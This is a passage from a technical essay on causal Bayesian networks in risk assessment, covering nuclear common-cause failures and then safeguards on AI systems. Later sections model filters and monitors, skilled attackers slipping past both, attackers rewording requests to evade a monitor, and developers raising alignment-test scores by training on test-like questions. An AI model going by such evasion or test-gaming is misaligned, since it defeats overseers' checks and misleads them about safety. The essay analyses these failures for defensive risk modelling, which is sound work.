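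Kelly, Shen and colleagues (2010), in *Common-Cause Failure Treatment in Event Assessment*, discuss a nuclear plant with two emergency diesel generators. Let Q be the total probability that a generator fails when needed. Of the failure events on record, a fraction a2 disabled both generators and the rest, a1 = 1 − a2, disabled one. The probability that both fail is

P(both fail) = (a1 × Q)² + a2 × Q

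The first term covers two separate failures, and the second covers a common cause. If Q is 0.01 and a2 is 0.03, the total is 0.039%, about four times the 0.01% that independent generators would give. The common cause accounts for three quarters of the total.

Now suppose that one generator fails in a test and the cause may be shared. Dividing the formula by Q gives the probability that the other generator fails as well:

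P(second fails | first failed) = a1² × Q + a2 = 3.9%

If the staff deliberately take the first generator out of service, the second still has its ordinary 1% chance of failing. In the network, arrows run from a shared cause to each generator, forming a back-door path between them. Taking a generator out of service deletes the arrow into it, whereas finding it broken is evidence about the shared cause.

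| What has happened to the first generator | Probability that the second fails |
|---|---|
| Staff took it out of service | 1% |
| It failed, and the cause may be shared | 3.9% |
| It failed, and the cause cannot be shared | 0.97% |

The last figure is slightly below 1% because the analyst has ruled out a common-cause failure, which is still possible when staff remove a generator.

The importance measures now also depend on the reading. The first generator's risk achievement worth is 100 if the analyst treats the generator as found broken and 25 if the analyst treats it as removed. *Common Cause Failures in PSA Applications* (Bäckström, He and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways to handle an unavailable component. "No CCF" leaves the probabilities of common-cause failures unchanged, which corresponds to setting. "Conditional CCF" updates them given the failure, which corresponds to observing.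 "Full CCF" assumes that every common-cause failure involving the component has happened. In the diesel example, the second generator would then be certain to fail, and the risk achievement worth would be about 2,500. Bäckström, He and colleagues work for a maker of risk software, whose program lets users choose an option for each category of events. A published importance figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which option the analyst chose.

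American regulators mostly deal with the observing question. After an inspection finds a deficiency at a plant, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) estimates how much risk the deficiency created. NRC's *Basis for the Treatment of Potential Common-Cause Failure* (2018) tells analysts to condition the probability of a common-cause failure on the failure that inspectors observed. It warns that leaving the probability at its usual value will always underestimate the risk. In the diesel example, an analyst who did so would use 1% where the evidence supports 3.9%. The analyst would be answering a question about setting when the task is to learn from an observation, which is the reverse of the mistake in the safety studies that read a conditional probability as an effect.

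The document has no rule for planned maintenance. It mentions using risk models to schedule maintenance only to contrast this with the retrospective assessments it covers. But the reasoning about arrows gives an answer. If staff remove a generator on a date fixed months ahead, the removal is not evidence of a shared defect, so the 1% applies. If they remove it early because it has begun to leak, the removal is partly an observation, and the analyst should raise the probability for the other generator.

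The two approaches also differ on what to do when the second generator passes a test. The NRC gives no credit for this in its retrospective assessments. Its analysts keep the failures that occurred but treat the successes as matters of chance, because if they counted every success, the assessed risk would always be zero, since no reactor core was damaged. Bäckström and colleagues describe a monitoring program in which the operator can exclude a common-cause failure after a successful test, which lowers the displayed risk. Both policies are defensible because they serve different purposes. Plant operators want to know the present risk and should use all the evidence they have, while the regulator is judging how dangerous a lapse was and doesn't want the result to depend on luck.

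### The dispute over lumped causes

Plant owners have objected to the conditional figure because the fraction a2 comes from failures with various causes, many of them unrelated to the failure under assessment. *Feasibility Study of Developing Alternative Common-Cause Failure Model for Event Assessment* (Ma, Knudsen and colleagues, 2021) reports the industry's argument that ignoring this biases the result. Kelly and colleagues had already acknowledged that the figure is approximate and may be too high or too low.

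In one NRC case, a diesel generator failed to start because paint had stuck parts of its fuel linkage together, and nobody had recently painted the other generator. A plant owner could call this an independent failure, which would put the second generator's probability of failure at 0.97% in the example above. The NRC defines the cause more broadly, as a failure to check that equipment works after maintenance, which could have affected either generator in other ways. That definition seems reasonable for judging the plant's maintenance, but it makes independence very hard to establish, because almost any fault looks like it could affect both generators if the analyst describes its cause broadly enough.

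Data suggest that lumping causes together affects the result. Wishart, Kiper and Beckton (2026), in *Review of the Causal Alpha Factor Method*, report that the common-cause fraction for extreme environmental stress is 0.219, about ten times the average for all causes. In the diesel formula, with Q still at 1%, this fraction would put the second generator's failure probability at 23%, compared with 3% for the average fraction. Wishart and colleagues argue that analysts should model such failures as consequences of the storm or flood, which would make the common cause explicit in the model.

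Kelly and colleagues proposed replacing the lumped fraction with a Bayesian network in which nine causes, such as design errors and inadequate procedures, have arrows to both generators. A full table for each generator would need 512 rows, so they assumed that each cause acts separately. The network then needs only one failure probability per cause, plus one for everything else. With illustrative numbers, the probability that the second generator fails, given that the first has failed, ranges from 0.62% to 0.95% depending on which single cause is known to be present. In this network, once an analyst knows the state of every shared cause, the first generator's failure gives no further information about the second. Conditioning on the causes blocks the back-door paths, so the second generator's failure probability is the same whether the first generator broke or staff removed it.

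O'Connor and Mosleh developed two further models, the partial alpha factor model and the general dependency model. The partial alpha factor model splits the common-cause fraction by cause and counts only the causes that two components share. In their worked example, the fraction is 3.9% for two pumps with the same maintenance team and location, compared with 0.1% for two pumps that share only an installation procedure. The general dependency model is a Bayesian network that also links components of different types. It has three parameters for each cause: how likely the cause is to be present, how likely it is to spread to another component, and how likely a component is to fail when exposed to it.

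O'Connor and Mosleh apply the second model to a cooling system with two generators and three pumps. Learning that one pump has failed raises the probability of system failure from 0.02% to 3.8%, partly because the same team maintains both generators. Under their assumed failure probabilities, taking that pump out of service would raise it to only about 0.6%, because the system would then depend mainly on the second generator. An engineer who used the 3.8% to decide whether to shut the pump down for a day's maintenance would overstate the risk about sixfold.

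Ma and colleagues compared the two models for the NRC and preferred the first, based on the available data, the software changes required and ease of use. But any method that separates causes has problems with data. Wishart and colleagues, who work for an industry research institute and a reactor manufacturer, examined a related method. They found that the main database allows only one cause per failure, although many failures have several, and that its coders sometimes gave the same event different causes. About a quarter of the method's estimates had an error factor above 20, meaning the upper end of the plausible range was more than 20 times the middle value. They recommend excluding such estimates. The industry's objection to lumping is sound, but the records often contain too little data to estimate causes separately, and analysts mostly still use the lumped fraction.

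### When observing is the right question

Conditioning is the correct calculation whenever someone has learned something and wants to know what else is likely to be true. For example, suppose that 1% of sessions on an AI system are attacks, and that an alarm goes off in 90% of attacks and 5% of other sessions. When the alarm goes off, the probability of an attack rises to 15%. If an engineer triggers the alarm to test it, the probability stays at 1%.

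Triage is another case. Suppose an inspector can visit only a few organisations in the exposure example and knows only which of them have the safeguard on. The inspector should start with those, because misuse is more than twice as common among them. Diagnosis works the same way. In Kelly and colleagues' network, a generator failure raises the probability of an internal fault from 1.5% to about 3%, which makes an internal fault the most likely of the nine causes and a sensible one to check first.

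Layered safeguards raise both questions, and the answers can be far apart. Suppose that a filter screens requests to an AI system and a monitor checks the system's outputs. An attack succeeds only if both miss it. One attempt in ten comes from a skilled attacker, and for a given kind of attacker the two layers miss attacks independently. The numbers are again invented:

| Attacker | Share of attempts | Probability that the filter misses | Probability that the monitor misses |
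|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Other | 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

Overall, the filter misses 6.8% of attempts and the monitor alone would miss 4.9%. In practice, 2.0% of attempts succeed, six times the 0.33% expected if the misses were independent, because skilled attackers tend to get past both layers. When security staff discover that an attacker has beaten the filter, the chance that the monitor misses the attack too is 30%. If they switch the filter off for an update, the monitor will miss 4.9% of attempts, assuming that the mix of attackers stays the same.

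Standard nuclear methods would probably miss this dependence. They include common-cause failures only among redundant components of the same system, so they would treat a filter and a monitor that work in different ways as independent. The NRC says this restriction may understate risk. The general dependency model would be a better starting point because it allows one cause to affect different kinds of components with different probabilities.

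The filter's value depends on what changes when we set it to on rather than off. The filter stops 93% of attempts, but setting it to on reduces successful attacks by only 59%, from 4.9% to 2.0%, because the monitor would have caught most of the attempts that the filter stops.

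## When may an arc be read as a cause?

Graph surgery deletes the arrows into a safeguard, so its result depends on which way the analyst has drawn the arrows. Probabilities alone do not determine the correct direction. Suppose the records of a large group of organisations show that half have a safeguard on, and that 2% of these suffer serious harm within a year, compared with 6% of the others. At least three causal explanations fit these figures exactly.

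The safeguard may prevent harm, in which case an arrow runs from S to H and the records supply the tables directly. Harm may instead affect the safeguard. The arrow runs from H to S if, for example, intruders disable the safeguard once inside and analysts record its state only at the end of the year. In this graph, harm has a probability of 4%, and the safeguard is on in 25% of the organisations that suffered harm and 51% of the rest. Or a hidden common cause, such as carefulness, may influence both, with no arrow between S and H. The records fit this graph if, for example, half of the organisations are careful, 90% of the careful ones and 10% of the others have the safeguard on, and 1.5% of the careful ones and 6.5% of the others suffer harm.

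| Graph | Harm where the safeguard is seen on | Harm if someone sets the safeguard on |
|---|---|---|
| S → H | 2% | 2% |
| H → S | 2% | 4% |
| S ← carefulness → H | 2% | 4% |

If the arrow runs from S to H, making the safeguard compulsory lowers the probability of harm from 4% to 2%. In the other two graphs, this intervention removes the arrow into S, leaving no connection between S and H, so the probability of harm stays at 4%.

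More records of the same kind would not help. They would not even determine the probability tables of the hidden-cause graph. The same records would also fit if 80% of careful organisations and 20% of the others had the safeguard on, with harm rates of 0.67% and 7.33% respectively. *Intervention and Identifiability in Latent Variable Modelling* explains that the tables are undetermined because a hidden two-state cause of two other two-state nodes involves five unknown probabilities, but observation supplies only three independent frequencies. The paper proposes interventions as a remedy when researchers already know the causal structure. For example, a training programme that made more organisations careful and changed nothing else would supply three new frequencies and add only one unknown, the new share of careful organisations. This would usually be enough to determine the tables.

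### Markov equivalence

Two graphs over the same nodes are Markov equivalent if they imply the same conditional independences. Two quantities are conditionally independent if neither gives any information about the other once certain other quantities are known. Equivalent graphs can represent exactly the same joint distributions. S → H and H → S are equivalent because neither implies any independence. The hidden-cause graph is not Markov equivalent to them because it has an extra node, but it can also produce any joint distribution of the two recorded quantities.

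*Causal Structural Modeling of Survey Questionnaires via a Bootstrapped Ordinal Bayesian Network* works through the 25 graphs with three nodes. Suppose the true graph is a chain in which high blood pressure causes heart attacks and heart attacks cause death. With enough data, independence tests eliminate 22 graphs. The three that remain are the true chain, the same chain reversed, and a graph in which heart attacks cause both high blood pressure and death. All three imply only one independence, between blood pressure and death given heart attack, so independence tests cannot distinguish them however large the sample.

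Data can sometimes determine the direction of arrows, because a collider produces a pattern that neither a chain nor a common cause would. In the earlier audit example, size and threat were unrelated across all organisations but related among the audited ones. In general, two graphs are equivalent if they join the same pairs of nodes and have the same colliders, counting only colliders whose two parents are not joined by an arrow. In the exposure example, an arrow joins every pair of nodes, so there are no such colliders, and all six ways of directing the three arrows without creating a loop are equivalent.

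### What a causal reading assumes

Dawid (2010), in *Beware of the DAG!*, warns against reading causes off a directed acyclic graph (DAG), the kind of graph that a Bayesian network uses. A graph is a geometric object with no built-in connection to probabilities or causes, so anyone who uses it to represent them has to say what the arrows mean. He objects that researchers appear to draw causal conclusions from independences in observational data, when those conclusions rest on assumptions they have not stated or justified. He wants to keep formal causal language separate from intuitive causal assumptions.

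His own framework, based on statistical decision theory, makes the assumptions explicit by adding interventions to the model, like the switch in the exposure example. The analyst must then state which probabilities stay the same when the switch changes position. Pearl's *Causation and decision* (2022) finds this framework compatible with causal graphs in many respects. For a risk modeller, the disagreement is mostly about how much to write down. Pearl's rules for surgery are only as reliable as the assumptions below, and a diagram doesn't show whether anyone has checked them.

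Under the causal Markov condition, a node is independent of everything except its own effects, given the states of its direct causes. Suppose that a software update crashes one server in ten, and that a crash disables both the filter and the monitor. An analyst draws an arrow from the update to each safeguard and gives each a 10% chance of failing after an update. This network treats the two failures as independent once the update is known, so the calculated chance that both fail is 1%, when it is really 10%. Adding the crash as a node between the update and the two safeguards corrects the error.

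The philosopher Nancy Cartwright argues that such a node need not exist. In her view, the condition typically fails when a cause works by chance and has by-products, because the cause may produce its main effect and its by-products together or not at all, with no event in between. Hausman and Woodward (2004), in *Modularity and the Causal Markov Condition*, doubt that it typically fails in such cases. Software and machinery nearly always have some intermediate event, so an analyst who sees two safeguards fail together more often than their tables predict should look for a missing node, even if Cartwright is right about chance in general.

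The same philosophers also disagree about whether the condition needs separate support. Hausman and Woodward (1999), in *Independence, invariance and the causal Markov condition*, argued that it follows from the idea that causes can be used to manipulate their effects. After Cartwright criticised the argument, they acknowledged gaps in it and published a reconstruction. Cartwright (2006), in *From metaphysics to method*, replied that the proof is invalid and that its premise is that any relation that passes a particular kind of test is causal, not that causes can be used to manipulate effects. If Hausman and Woodward are right, an analyst who knows that people can manipulate each node separately can infer the independences from that alone. It seems unwise to depend on this while the proof is in dispute, especially when analysts can test many of the independences directly against records of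 joint failures.

Causal sufficiency means that the graph includes every common cause of any two of its nodes. The analyst can leave out a cause that influences only one node, since that node's table already reflects it. But if the analyst leaves out a common cause, such as carefulness in the graph of AI developers, there is no arrow into the safeguard for surgery to delete, and the calculated effect of the safeguard is simply the observed 68% reduction.

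An omitted common cause can also imitate an effect that is real. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* gives a pair of equations that can be read as follows, with X as threat, Y as the strength of a safeguard and Z as harm:

Y = aX + U

Z = bX + cY + V

U and V stand for everything else that influences Y and Z. Substituting the first equation into the second gives Z = (b + ac)X + W, where W = cU + V. The new equation for harm fits the same data, but it no longer includes the safeguard. Read causally, the original equations imply that strengthening the safeguard by one unit changes harm by c, while the new version implies no change. The two versions differ because U now influences both the safeguard and harm, which makes it an unlisted common cause.

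### Faithfulness

Analysts who learn a graph from data usually must also assume faithfulness, meaning that every independence in the data follows from the shape of the graph. This assumption fails when two influences happen to cancel. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, X affects Y directly with strength a, and also through Z with strength bc. If a = −bc, no intervention on X changes Y, even though X directly causes Y.

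The strict safeguard halves misuse at each level of exposure but attracts attackers. If it raises the share of organisations under high exposure from 10% to 31.1%, misuse is 1.9% with the safeguard on or off. An algorithm that assumes faithfulness will find the safeguard and misuse unrelated and leave out the arrow between them. It will also find that they become related once exposure is known, which is the pattern a collider produces, so it will draw arrows from both the safeguard and misuse into exposure. The resulting graph implies that reducing exposure would not affect misuse, but moving from high to low exposure would actually reduce misuse tenfold.

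Defenders of faithfulness reply that exact cancellation would be an extraordinary coincidence. That is plausible for natural systems whose causal strengths nobody has adjusted. Cartwright objects that people often want influences to cancel and design systems so that they do. This is a serious problem for risk models, because operators tighten safeguards when threats grow and relax them when threats recede. If an operator holds misuse at a target level, threat and misuse look unrelated. The cancellation needn't be exact, since an algorithm with limited data cannot distinguish a weak relation from none.

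### Modularity and its critics

Surgery depends on modularity, which means that setting one node leaves the tables of the other nodes unchanged. In the exposure example, the table for misuse comes from organisations whose operators chose their own safeguards. Operators who have a safeguard forced on them may maintain it badly or grant more exceptions. Suppose the safeguard cuts misuse by half for operators who choose it but only by a tenth for everyone else. A mandate would then reduce misuse from 1.82% to 1.74%, not to the 1.4% that surgery predicts. The prediction would be wrong even if every arrow in the graph were right, because setting the safeguard node would have changed the table for misuse.

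Cartwright (2001), in *Modularity*, argues that causal systems are not modular in general. She distinguishes two versions of modularity. In the version just described, someone could replace the law for one effect and keep all the other laws. In the second, each effect has a cause of its own that affects nothing else directly. She sees no reason to assume that such a replacement is always possible, but most of her paper is about the second version.

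Cartwright's main example is a toaster. When the toast is done, a magnet releases a lever, which moves the rack and also breaks the electrical circuit. A bolt fixes the rack to the lever, so nothing in a working toaster can move the rack alone. She still thinks that the lever's movement causes the rack's. She also imagines a mechanism sealed in a vacuum, where opening it to affect one part would affect all of them. Someone who holds that all causal systems are modular would have to say either that such a device is impossible or that its parts do not cause each other to move.

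In defence, Hausman argues that the complete cause of an effect includes helping factors and the absence of disturbances, and that these differ between effects even when the main cause is the same. For instance, the bolt helps to move the rack but does not help to break the circuit. Cartwright answers that the bolt is part of what gives the toaster its particular design, not one of the causes operating within it. She adds that disturbances often break the connection between cause and effect altogether, whereas in a modular system they would have to merely raise or lower the effect.

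Pearl defends modularity by appealing to counterfactuals. He claimed in a seminar that without modularity, a question about what would have happened had one quantity been different would be ambiguous, because it would not specify what else stays fixed. Cartwright replies that any rule that always gives a definite answer removes the ambiguity, whether or not the rule relies on modularity. More broadly, she holds that causation is a loose cluster of relations and that methods must suit the system being studied. Pearl (2010) disputes this pluralism in *An Open Letter from Judea Pearl to Nancy Cartwright concerning “Causal Pluralism”* and says he has difficulty understanding it.

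Cartwright's examples show that modularity needs checking in each system, but they do not undermine surgery on safeguards that people can and do switch separately. When two safeguards cannot be switched separately, like the lever and the rack, the analyst can change the graph. If a vendor sells a filter and a logging tool with a single switch, nobody can set the filter alone, so one node should represent the whole product.

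She also shows that an unclean intervention can still be informative. Giving patients a medicine puts the drug in their bodies but also makes them feel cared for, which may help them recover. Medical researchers give the control group a dummy treatment that they expect to have the same psychological effect, instead of looking for a way to deliver the drug without it. A monitor on an AI system could have a similar side effect, since attackers who hear about it may stay away even if it detects nothing. Testers who wanted to measure detection alone could announce the monitor in every organisation and run it in half of them.

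### Arcs learned from data

Some algorithms run independence tests and discard the graphs that conflict with the results. Others search for the graph with the best score, usually one that rewards close fit and penalises extra parameters. With ordinary probability tables, neither kind can distinguish between Markov equivalent graphs. For example, S → H and H → S both reproduce the recorded frequencies exactly and need three parameters, so they get the same score. *Causal Structural Modeling of Survey Questionnaires* points out that many programs nevertheless return a single graph. Some arrows in that graph may have an arbitrary direction, and the user cannot tell which ones from the picture.

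The same paper offers a method that can find a unique graph when survey answers have a natural order, such as from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". It can do this because it makes assumptions about how ordered answers depend on their causes, so its arrows are only as reliable as those assumptions. The method also repeats the search on resampled data to show how certain each arrow is. It would not help with only an on/off safeguard and a yes/no harm, because an arrow in either direction can perfectly match any frequencies of their four combinations.

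An analyst who has learned a graph should have the program return the whole equivalence class, and treat an arc as a candidate cause only if it has the same direction in every graph in the class. Dates can narrow the class, since misuse in March cannot have caused someone to turn on a filter in January. Neither step rules out a hidden common cause, and many learning methods assume there is none.

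### Arcs drawn by experts

Experts tend to draw arrows from what they believe are causes to their effects, so their graphs can more reasonably be read as causal if those beliefs are sound. The probability tables may still not be causal, because experts asked about harm "with" a safeguard may think of the people who already use it rather than the effect of introducing it, as the construction practitioners in Jordan may have done.

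Suppose the safeguard in the example of the careful developers is a filter, and an expert knows all the figures. The expert should answer 1.17% when asked, "If you saw the filter on at a developer, how likely would harm be?", because that developer is probably careful. The expert should answer 2.25% when asked, "If we turned the filter on at a developer, how likely would harm be?"

A phrase such as "given that the filter is on" leaves the expert to choose between these questions. To elicit the effect of setting the filter, an interviewer could say:

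> Picture 1,000 developers picked at random from the whole industry, whatever safeguards they have now. On 1 January our engineers turn the filter on at all of them and keep it on all year. We make no other change ourselves, but please allow for anything that would follow from the filter being on, such as attackers changing their methods. At how many of the 1,000 would serious harm happen during the year? Now picture the same 1,000 developers with the filter kept off all year. At how many would serious harm happen?

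Random selection stops the expert from inferring anything about a developer from its filter, and naming the engineers makes clear that the developers did not choose. The question asks the expert to allow for consequences because an expert told that "nothing else changes" could also hold the attackers' behaviour fixed and leave out part of the effect. It asks about the same developers twice so that the expert does not compare different kinds of company.

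This wording gives an overall effect. When the table has other parents, the interviewer also fixes their states to fill in each row, for example by picking the 1,000 from developers under high threat. If those parents include every common cause of the filter and harm, the "saw" and "turned on" questions should get the same answer within a row. The interviewer should ask both questions for a few rows, and ask why if the answers differ. The expert may mention a common cause missing from the graph, or may expect a filter to work less well when outsiders impose it, which would be a failure of modularity.

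### Arcs copied from fault trees

When engineers convert a fault tree into a Bayesian network, some of the arrows they copy represent physical causes. For example, a generator's failure stops the pump it powers. Other arrows only express definitions. If "cooling lost" is short for "both pumps have stopped", the phrase describes the state of the pumps, not a further event that they cause.

Causal and definitional arrows follow the same arithmetic and differ only when someone sets a node. If "cooling lost" is defined as the failure of both pumps, setting it directly to "no" deletes that definition and allows a state in which both pumps have failed but cooling is not lost, which is impossible by definition. An engineer who wants to know how much a backup would help has to add the backup as a node and redefine "cooling lost" as the failure of both pumps and the backup. Likewise, if "attack succeeds"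 means only that the filter and the monitor both missed the attack, a team can improve either safeguard but cannot set the result directly.

A converted fault tree can also lack arrows that a causal network needs. Fault trees describe how components fail and how those failures combine, so a filter appears as something that either stops an attack or misses it. They normally leave out the possibility that the filter also changes how many attacks arrive.

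### A test for each arc

The Stanford Encyclopedia lists four conditions, from work by Woodward and Hitchcock, for an intervention that can show whether X causes Y. The intervention must take complete control of X, must not affect Y except through X, must not result from anything that affects Y by another route, and must leave Y's other causes alone unless they lie on the path from X to Y. It also defines a direct cause as one that still makes a difference when interventions hold every other variable in the system fixed. Together with the assumptions above, these yield a test for an arrow from X to Y:

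1. Is Y defined in terms of X? If so, keep the arrow for the arithmetic but never set Y directly.
2. What action would change X, regardless of its usual causes? If every such action also directly changes another node, merge the two nodes or add an arrow for the side effect.
3. With Y's other parents fixed, would that action change the probability of Y? If not, delete the arrow.
4. Does anything influence both X and Y, including whatever might prompt the action? If so, add it to the graph.
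5. After the action, would the other nodes still respond to their parents as they did in the data, or as the expert imagined? If not, get new tables for the situation that the action creates.
6. What supports the direction of the arrow apart from a correlation? An experiment, dated records or a known mechanism could do so. If nothing does, reverse the arrow where that creates no loop, refit the tables, and report the safeguard effect both ways.

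In the exposure example, the arrow from the safeguard to misuse easily passes the first three questions. Misuse is not defined by the safeguard, engineers can switch the safeguard on, and doing so halves misuse at each level of exposure. The fifth question is harder, since organisations might use the safeguard half-heartedly if it were mandated. The arrow from exposure to the safeguard needs the most attention at the sixth question, because if it were reversed, the safeguard would be harmful overall. Dated records would help establish its direction. If most threatened organisations were already under attack when they turned the safeguard on, the arrow probably runs from exposure to the safeguard, whereas attacks that began only afterwards would suggest that the safeguard attracted them.

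## Which change does a claim about a safeguard describe?

The safeguard in the exposure example stays on or off all year, so it is fairly clear what turning it on means. Many other safeguards, such as smoke detectors and monitors on AI systems, act only when something looks wrong. If a network has a node for whether such a safeguard acted, setting that node to "on" means making the safeguard act whether or not anything looks wrong, which nobody plans to do.

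Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 1% of sessions on an AI system are attacks. A monitor raises an alarm in 90% of attacks and in 2% of other sessions. Staff usually stop an attack when they get an alarm, so only 5% of those attacks cause harm. Half of the attacks that raise no alarm cause harm, and sessions without an attack never do. In the network, arrows run from attack to alarm and from both to harm.

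Alarms go off in 2.88% of sessions, and about two thirds of them are false. The observed rates of harm are

P(H | alarm) = (0.009 × 0.05) / 0.0288 = 1.56%

P(H | silent) = (0.001 × 0.50) / 0.9712 = 0.05%

Harm is 30 times as common in sessions with an alarm, because alarms go off mainly where there are attacks. Graph surgery removes this confounding:

P(H | do(alarm)) = 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.05%

P(H | do(silent)) = 0.01 × 0.50 = 0.5%

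The 0.05% describes a system where the alarm goes off in every session, so an analyst who reports that the monitor cuts harm by 90% would be mistaken, even though the arithmetic is right. That system would raise 35 times as many alarms as the real monitor, and staff would soon ignore them, so more than 5% of attacks with an alarm would cause harm.

The operator wants to compare having the monitor with not having it. The real monitor misses one attack in ten, so

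P(H | monitor installed) = 0.01 × (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.50) = 0.095%

Without a monitor there are no alarms, and the rate is 0.5%. The monitor therefore reduces harm by 81%.

| Calculation | Probability of harm per session |
|---|---|
| Alarm observed | 1.56% |
| Silence observed | 0.05% |
| Alarm forced on in every session | 0.05% |
| Alarm forced silent in every session | 0.5% |
| Monitor installed and working as designed | 0.095% |

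The difference between 81% and 90% is small only because this monitor detects 90% of attacks. In this example, the real reduction in harm is 90% multiplied by the share of attacks that the monitor detects. A monitor that detected 30% of attacks would reduce harm by 27%, but forcing its alarm on would still appear to reduce harm by 90%.

### States, mechanisms and policies

So far do(·) has meant a state intervention, which fixes a node in one state. A mechanism intervention gives the node a new probability table and lets it go on responding to its parents. Installing the monitor is a mechanism intervention on the alarm node. The old table has the alarm silent in every session, and the new one has it sounding in 90% of attacks and 2% of other sessions. To compute the result, the analyst replaces the old table with the new one in the factorisation:

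P(h | new mechanism) = sum over a and m of P(a) × P*(m | a) × P(h | a, m)

Here a is whether the session is an attack, m is whether the alarm sounds, and P* is the new table. A state intervention is the special case where every row of P* assigns probability 1 to the same state.

Ruiz-Tagle and colleagues define an intervention as enforcing a fixed value, state or distribution on a node. A fixed distribution is not enough to describe a monitor, which is useful because its alarms depend on whether there is an attack. An alarm that went off at random in 2.88% of sessions would create as much work for staff as the real monitor does, but it would reduce harm by only 2.6%.

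An analyst whose software can only set states can still calculate the monitor's effect by adding a root node for whether the monitor is installed, with an arrow into the alarm, much like the switch in the exposure example. Setting this node to "installed" gives 0.095%. For any safeguard that responds to threats, it helps to have one node for whether the safeguard is in place and another for whether it acted.

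The claim must also specify which table the safeguard will have. Suppose the operator makes the monitor more sensitive, so that it detects 95% of attacks but raises a false alarm in 10% of other sessions. The calculated reduction in harm rises from 81% to 85.5%, but staff have to handle nearly four times as many alarms. The 81% figure therefore applies only to a particular alarm threshold and workload.

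A policy intervention is a decision as an organisation would carry it out, including its side effects, so it may change several mechanisms at once. Suppose that the operator, relying on the new monitor, stops verifying users' identities, and attacks double to 2% of sessions. Harm is then 0.19%, which is 62% less than before the decision. The policy would increase harm only if attacks rose more than fivefold.

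Cartwright has criticised do(·) for representing an ideal change to one variable, when a real policy may alter many others, some of them unforeseen. Pearl (2018), in *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, replies that analysts can also compute the effects of compound interventions, as long as the model describes them. He is right about the mathematics, but the hardest part of the modeller's job is still to foresee the other changes, such as someone dropping the identity checks.

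Even routine maintenance does more than set a component to "working". Many kinds of equipment fail often when new, less often after that, and more often again as they wear out. Yu and Smith (2021), in *Causal Algebras on Chain Event Graphs with Informed Missingness for System Failure*, point out that a model of maintenance has to include this pattern because replacing a part restarts it. Replacing a part that has passed its early failure period could therefore make a failure more likely for a while. Scheduled maintenance also changes which defects are likely to occur, and it affects the records, since engineers learn only about the parts they chose to inspect. Yu and Smith warn that an analyst who treats a maintained system as if nobody had intervened in it can be badly misled. They represent such interventions with graphs built from event trees, which can handle sequences of events that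 differ between branches more easily than Bayesian networks.

### "Set alignment to high"

Some nodes name a desirable condition but no action that would produce it. An analyst can draw a node for an AI system's alignment (how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend) and give it the states "low" and "high". Software will then calculate P(H | do(alignment = high)), but it is much less clear what a developer would have to do to make alignment high. "Improve safety culture" has the same problem, since it could mean anonymous incident reports, longer deadlines or new managers.

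Epidemiologists have long argued about this question in the case of obesity. In 2008, Hernán and Taubman objected to estimates of how many deaths obesity causes, because people can reach the same body mass index, a measure of weight relative to height, in different ways, and their risk of dying may depend on how they did it. Vandenbroucke, Broadbent and Pearce (2016) reject this argument in *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology*, but illustrate it with hypothetical figures in which exercise prevents 100,000 deaths a year among obese people, diet prevents 50,000 and liposuction prevents none. On Hernán and Taubman's view, it would then be a mistake to give a single number of deaths from obesity, because the number depends on how obesity would be reduced. *The formal approach to quantitative causal inference in epidemiology* says that even "had there been no obesity" is ambiguous,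 because it does not specify whether people lost the weight from their waists or their hips, which probably makes a difference to heart disease.

The objection relies on a condition called consistency, which *Does water kill?* (Hernán, 2016) treats as a requirement for interpreting a number as a causal effect. Consistency means that someone observed in a given state has the same outcome they would have had if an intervention had put them there. It can fail when the state has several versions. *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* gives the example of mothers who start breastfeeding. Some continue for three months and others stop sooner, so mothers who start because of a programme may differ from those who chose to, and their babies may gain weight differently.

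The same thing could happen with alignment. Suppose developers can get a "high" score on an alignment test in two ways. Broad training changes how the system behaves in general and leaves a 0.2% chance of serious harm. Training on questions like those in the test leaves a 1% chance. If 80% of high-scoring systems had the broad training, the rate of harm among all high-scoring systems is 0.36%. An analyst could adjust for every confounder and still be wrong to promise 0.36% to a developer who plans to train on test questions.

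Vandenbroucke and colleagues make three replies to Hernán and Taubman. First, they argue that the proposed alternatives are just as vague. An hour of strenuous exercise a day could mean running or boxing, which have different effects on mortality. Second, they argue that nobody can tell in advance how much detail is enough. To find out whether "running" is specific enough, researchers would have to know whether sprinting and middle-distance running have the same effect, and so on without end. Third, they argue that the method sometimes hardly matters. Different drugs lower blood pressure by different mechanisms, but their benefits are broadly similar. In a later exchange, Broadbent, Vandenbroucke and Pearce (2016) complain in *Authors’ Reply to* that their opponents have never made clear what an intervention is or what makes one well defined.

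Pearl goes further and argues that the effect of obesity is well defined even if nobody can change obesity directly. In his account, do(obesity = x) describes an imaginary experiment in which nature sets a person's obesity to x, changes nothing else, and lets the body respond as usual. The effect doesn't depend on how a person might lose weight. He compares this with air pressure in a tyre. Nobody can change the pressure without changing the temperature, the volume or the amount of gas, but it still makes sense to ask how pressure affects the bumpiness of a ride. He accepts that body mass index is only a crude measure of obesity, which he thinks should be described by many factors.

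Knowing such an effect can be useful even when no policy corresponds to it. Pearl points out that if smoking had no effect on cancer, a cigarette tax could not reduce cancer by discouraging smoking. Likewise, if researchers found that a system's score on an alignment test had no effect on harm, a developer would have no reason to spend money on raising the score. The disagreement is also smaller in study design than in theory. According to *types of causes*, researchers would run and analyse a study of obesity in much the same way as a study of exercise.

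For claims about safeguards, Hernán and Taubman's practical argument seems stronger to me, because someone eventually has to act, and the estimate should describe that action.

Pearl's defence works when the node captures everything about the condition that affects harm, so that how the condition came about makes no difference. Tyre pressure meets this standard and blood pressure roughly does, but a score on an alignment test may well not. Analysts can check by comparing rates of harm among systems that reached the same score in different ways. If the rates differ, the network needs a node for the training method.

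When an action is only partly specified, its effect should be given as a range. Pearl notes that an instruction such as "paint the wall red or blue" does not determine a single result without further assumptions. In the alignment example, "get a high score" leads to a harm rate between 0.2% and 1%, depending on how developers achieve that score.

*Epidemiologic measures and policy formulation* lists what a causal claim must specify: the people or population concerned, two or more actions that someone could take over a stated period, and an outcome measured at a stated time. "Better alignment lowers risk" specifies none of these, whereas "Releasing our next model with this training stage, rather than without it, will lower the rate of serious misuse in its first year" specifies them all. Vandenbroucke and colleagues point out that more detail can always be added. An analyst can still stop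 once the remaining versions of the action would probably lead to similar rates of harm.

### Attackers who adapt

The monitor's 81% assumes that attackers go on behaving as they did before it arrived. Suppose they learn which requests set off the alarm and reword them, until the monitor detects only half of attacks. The rate of harm is then

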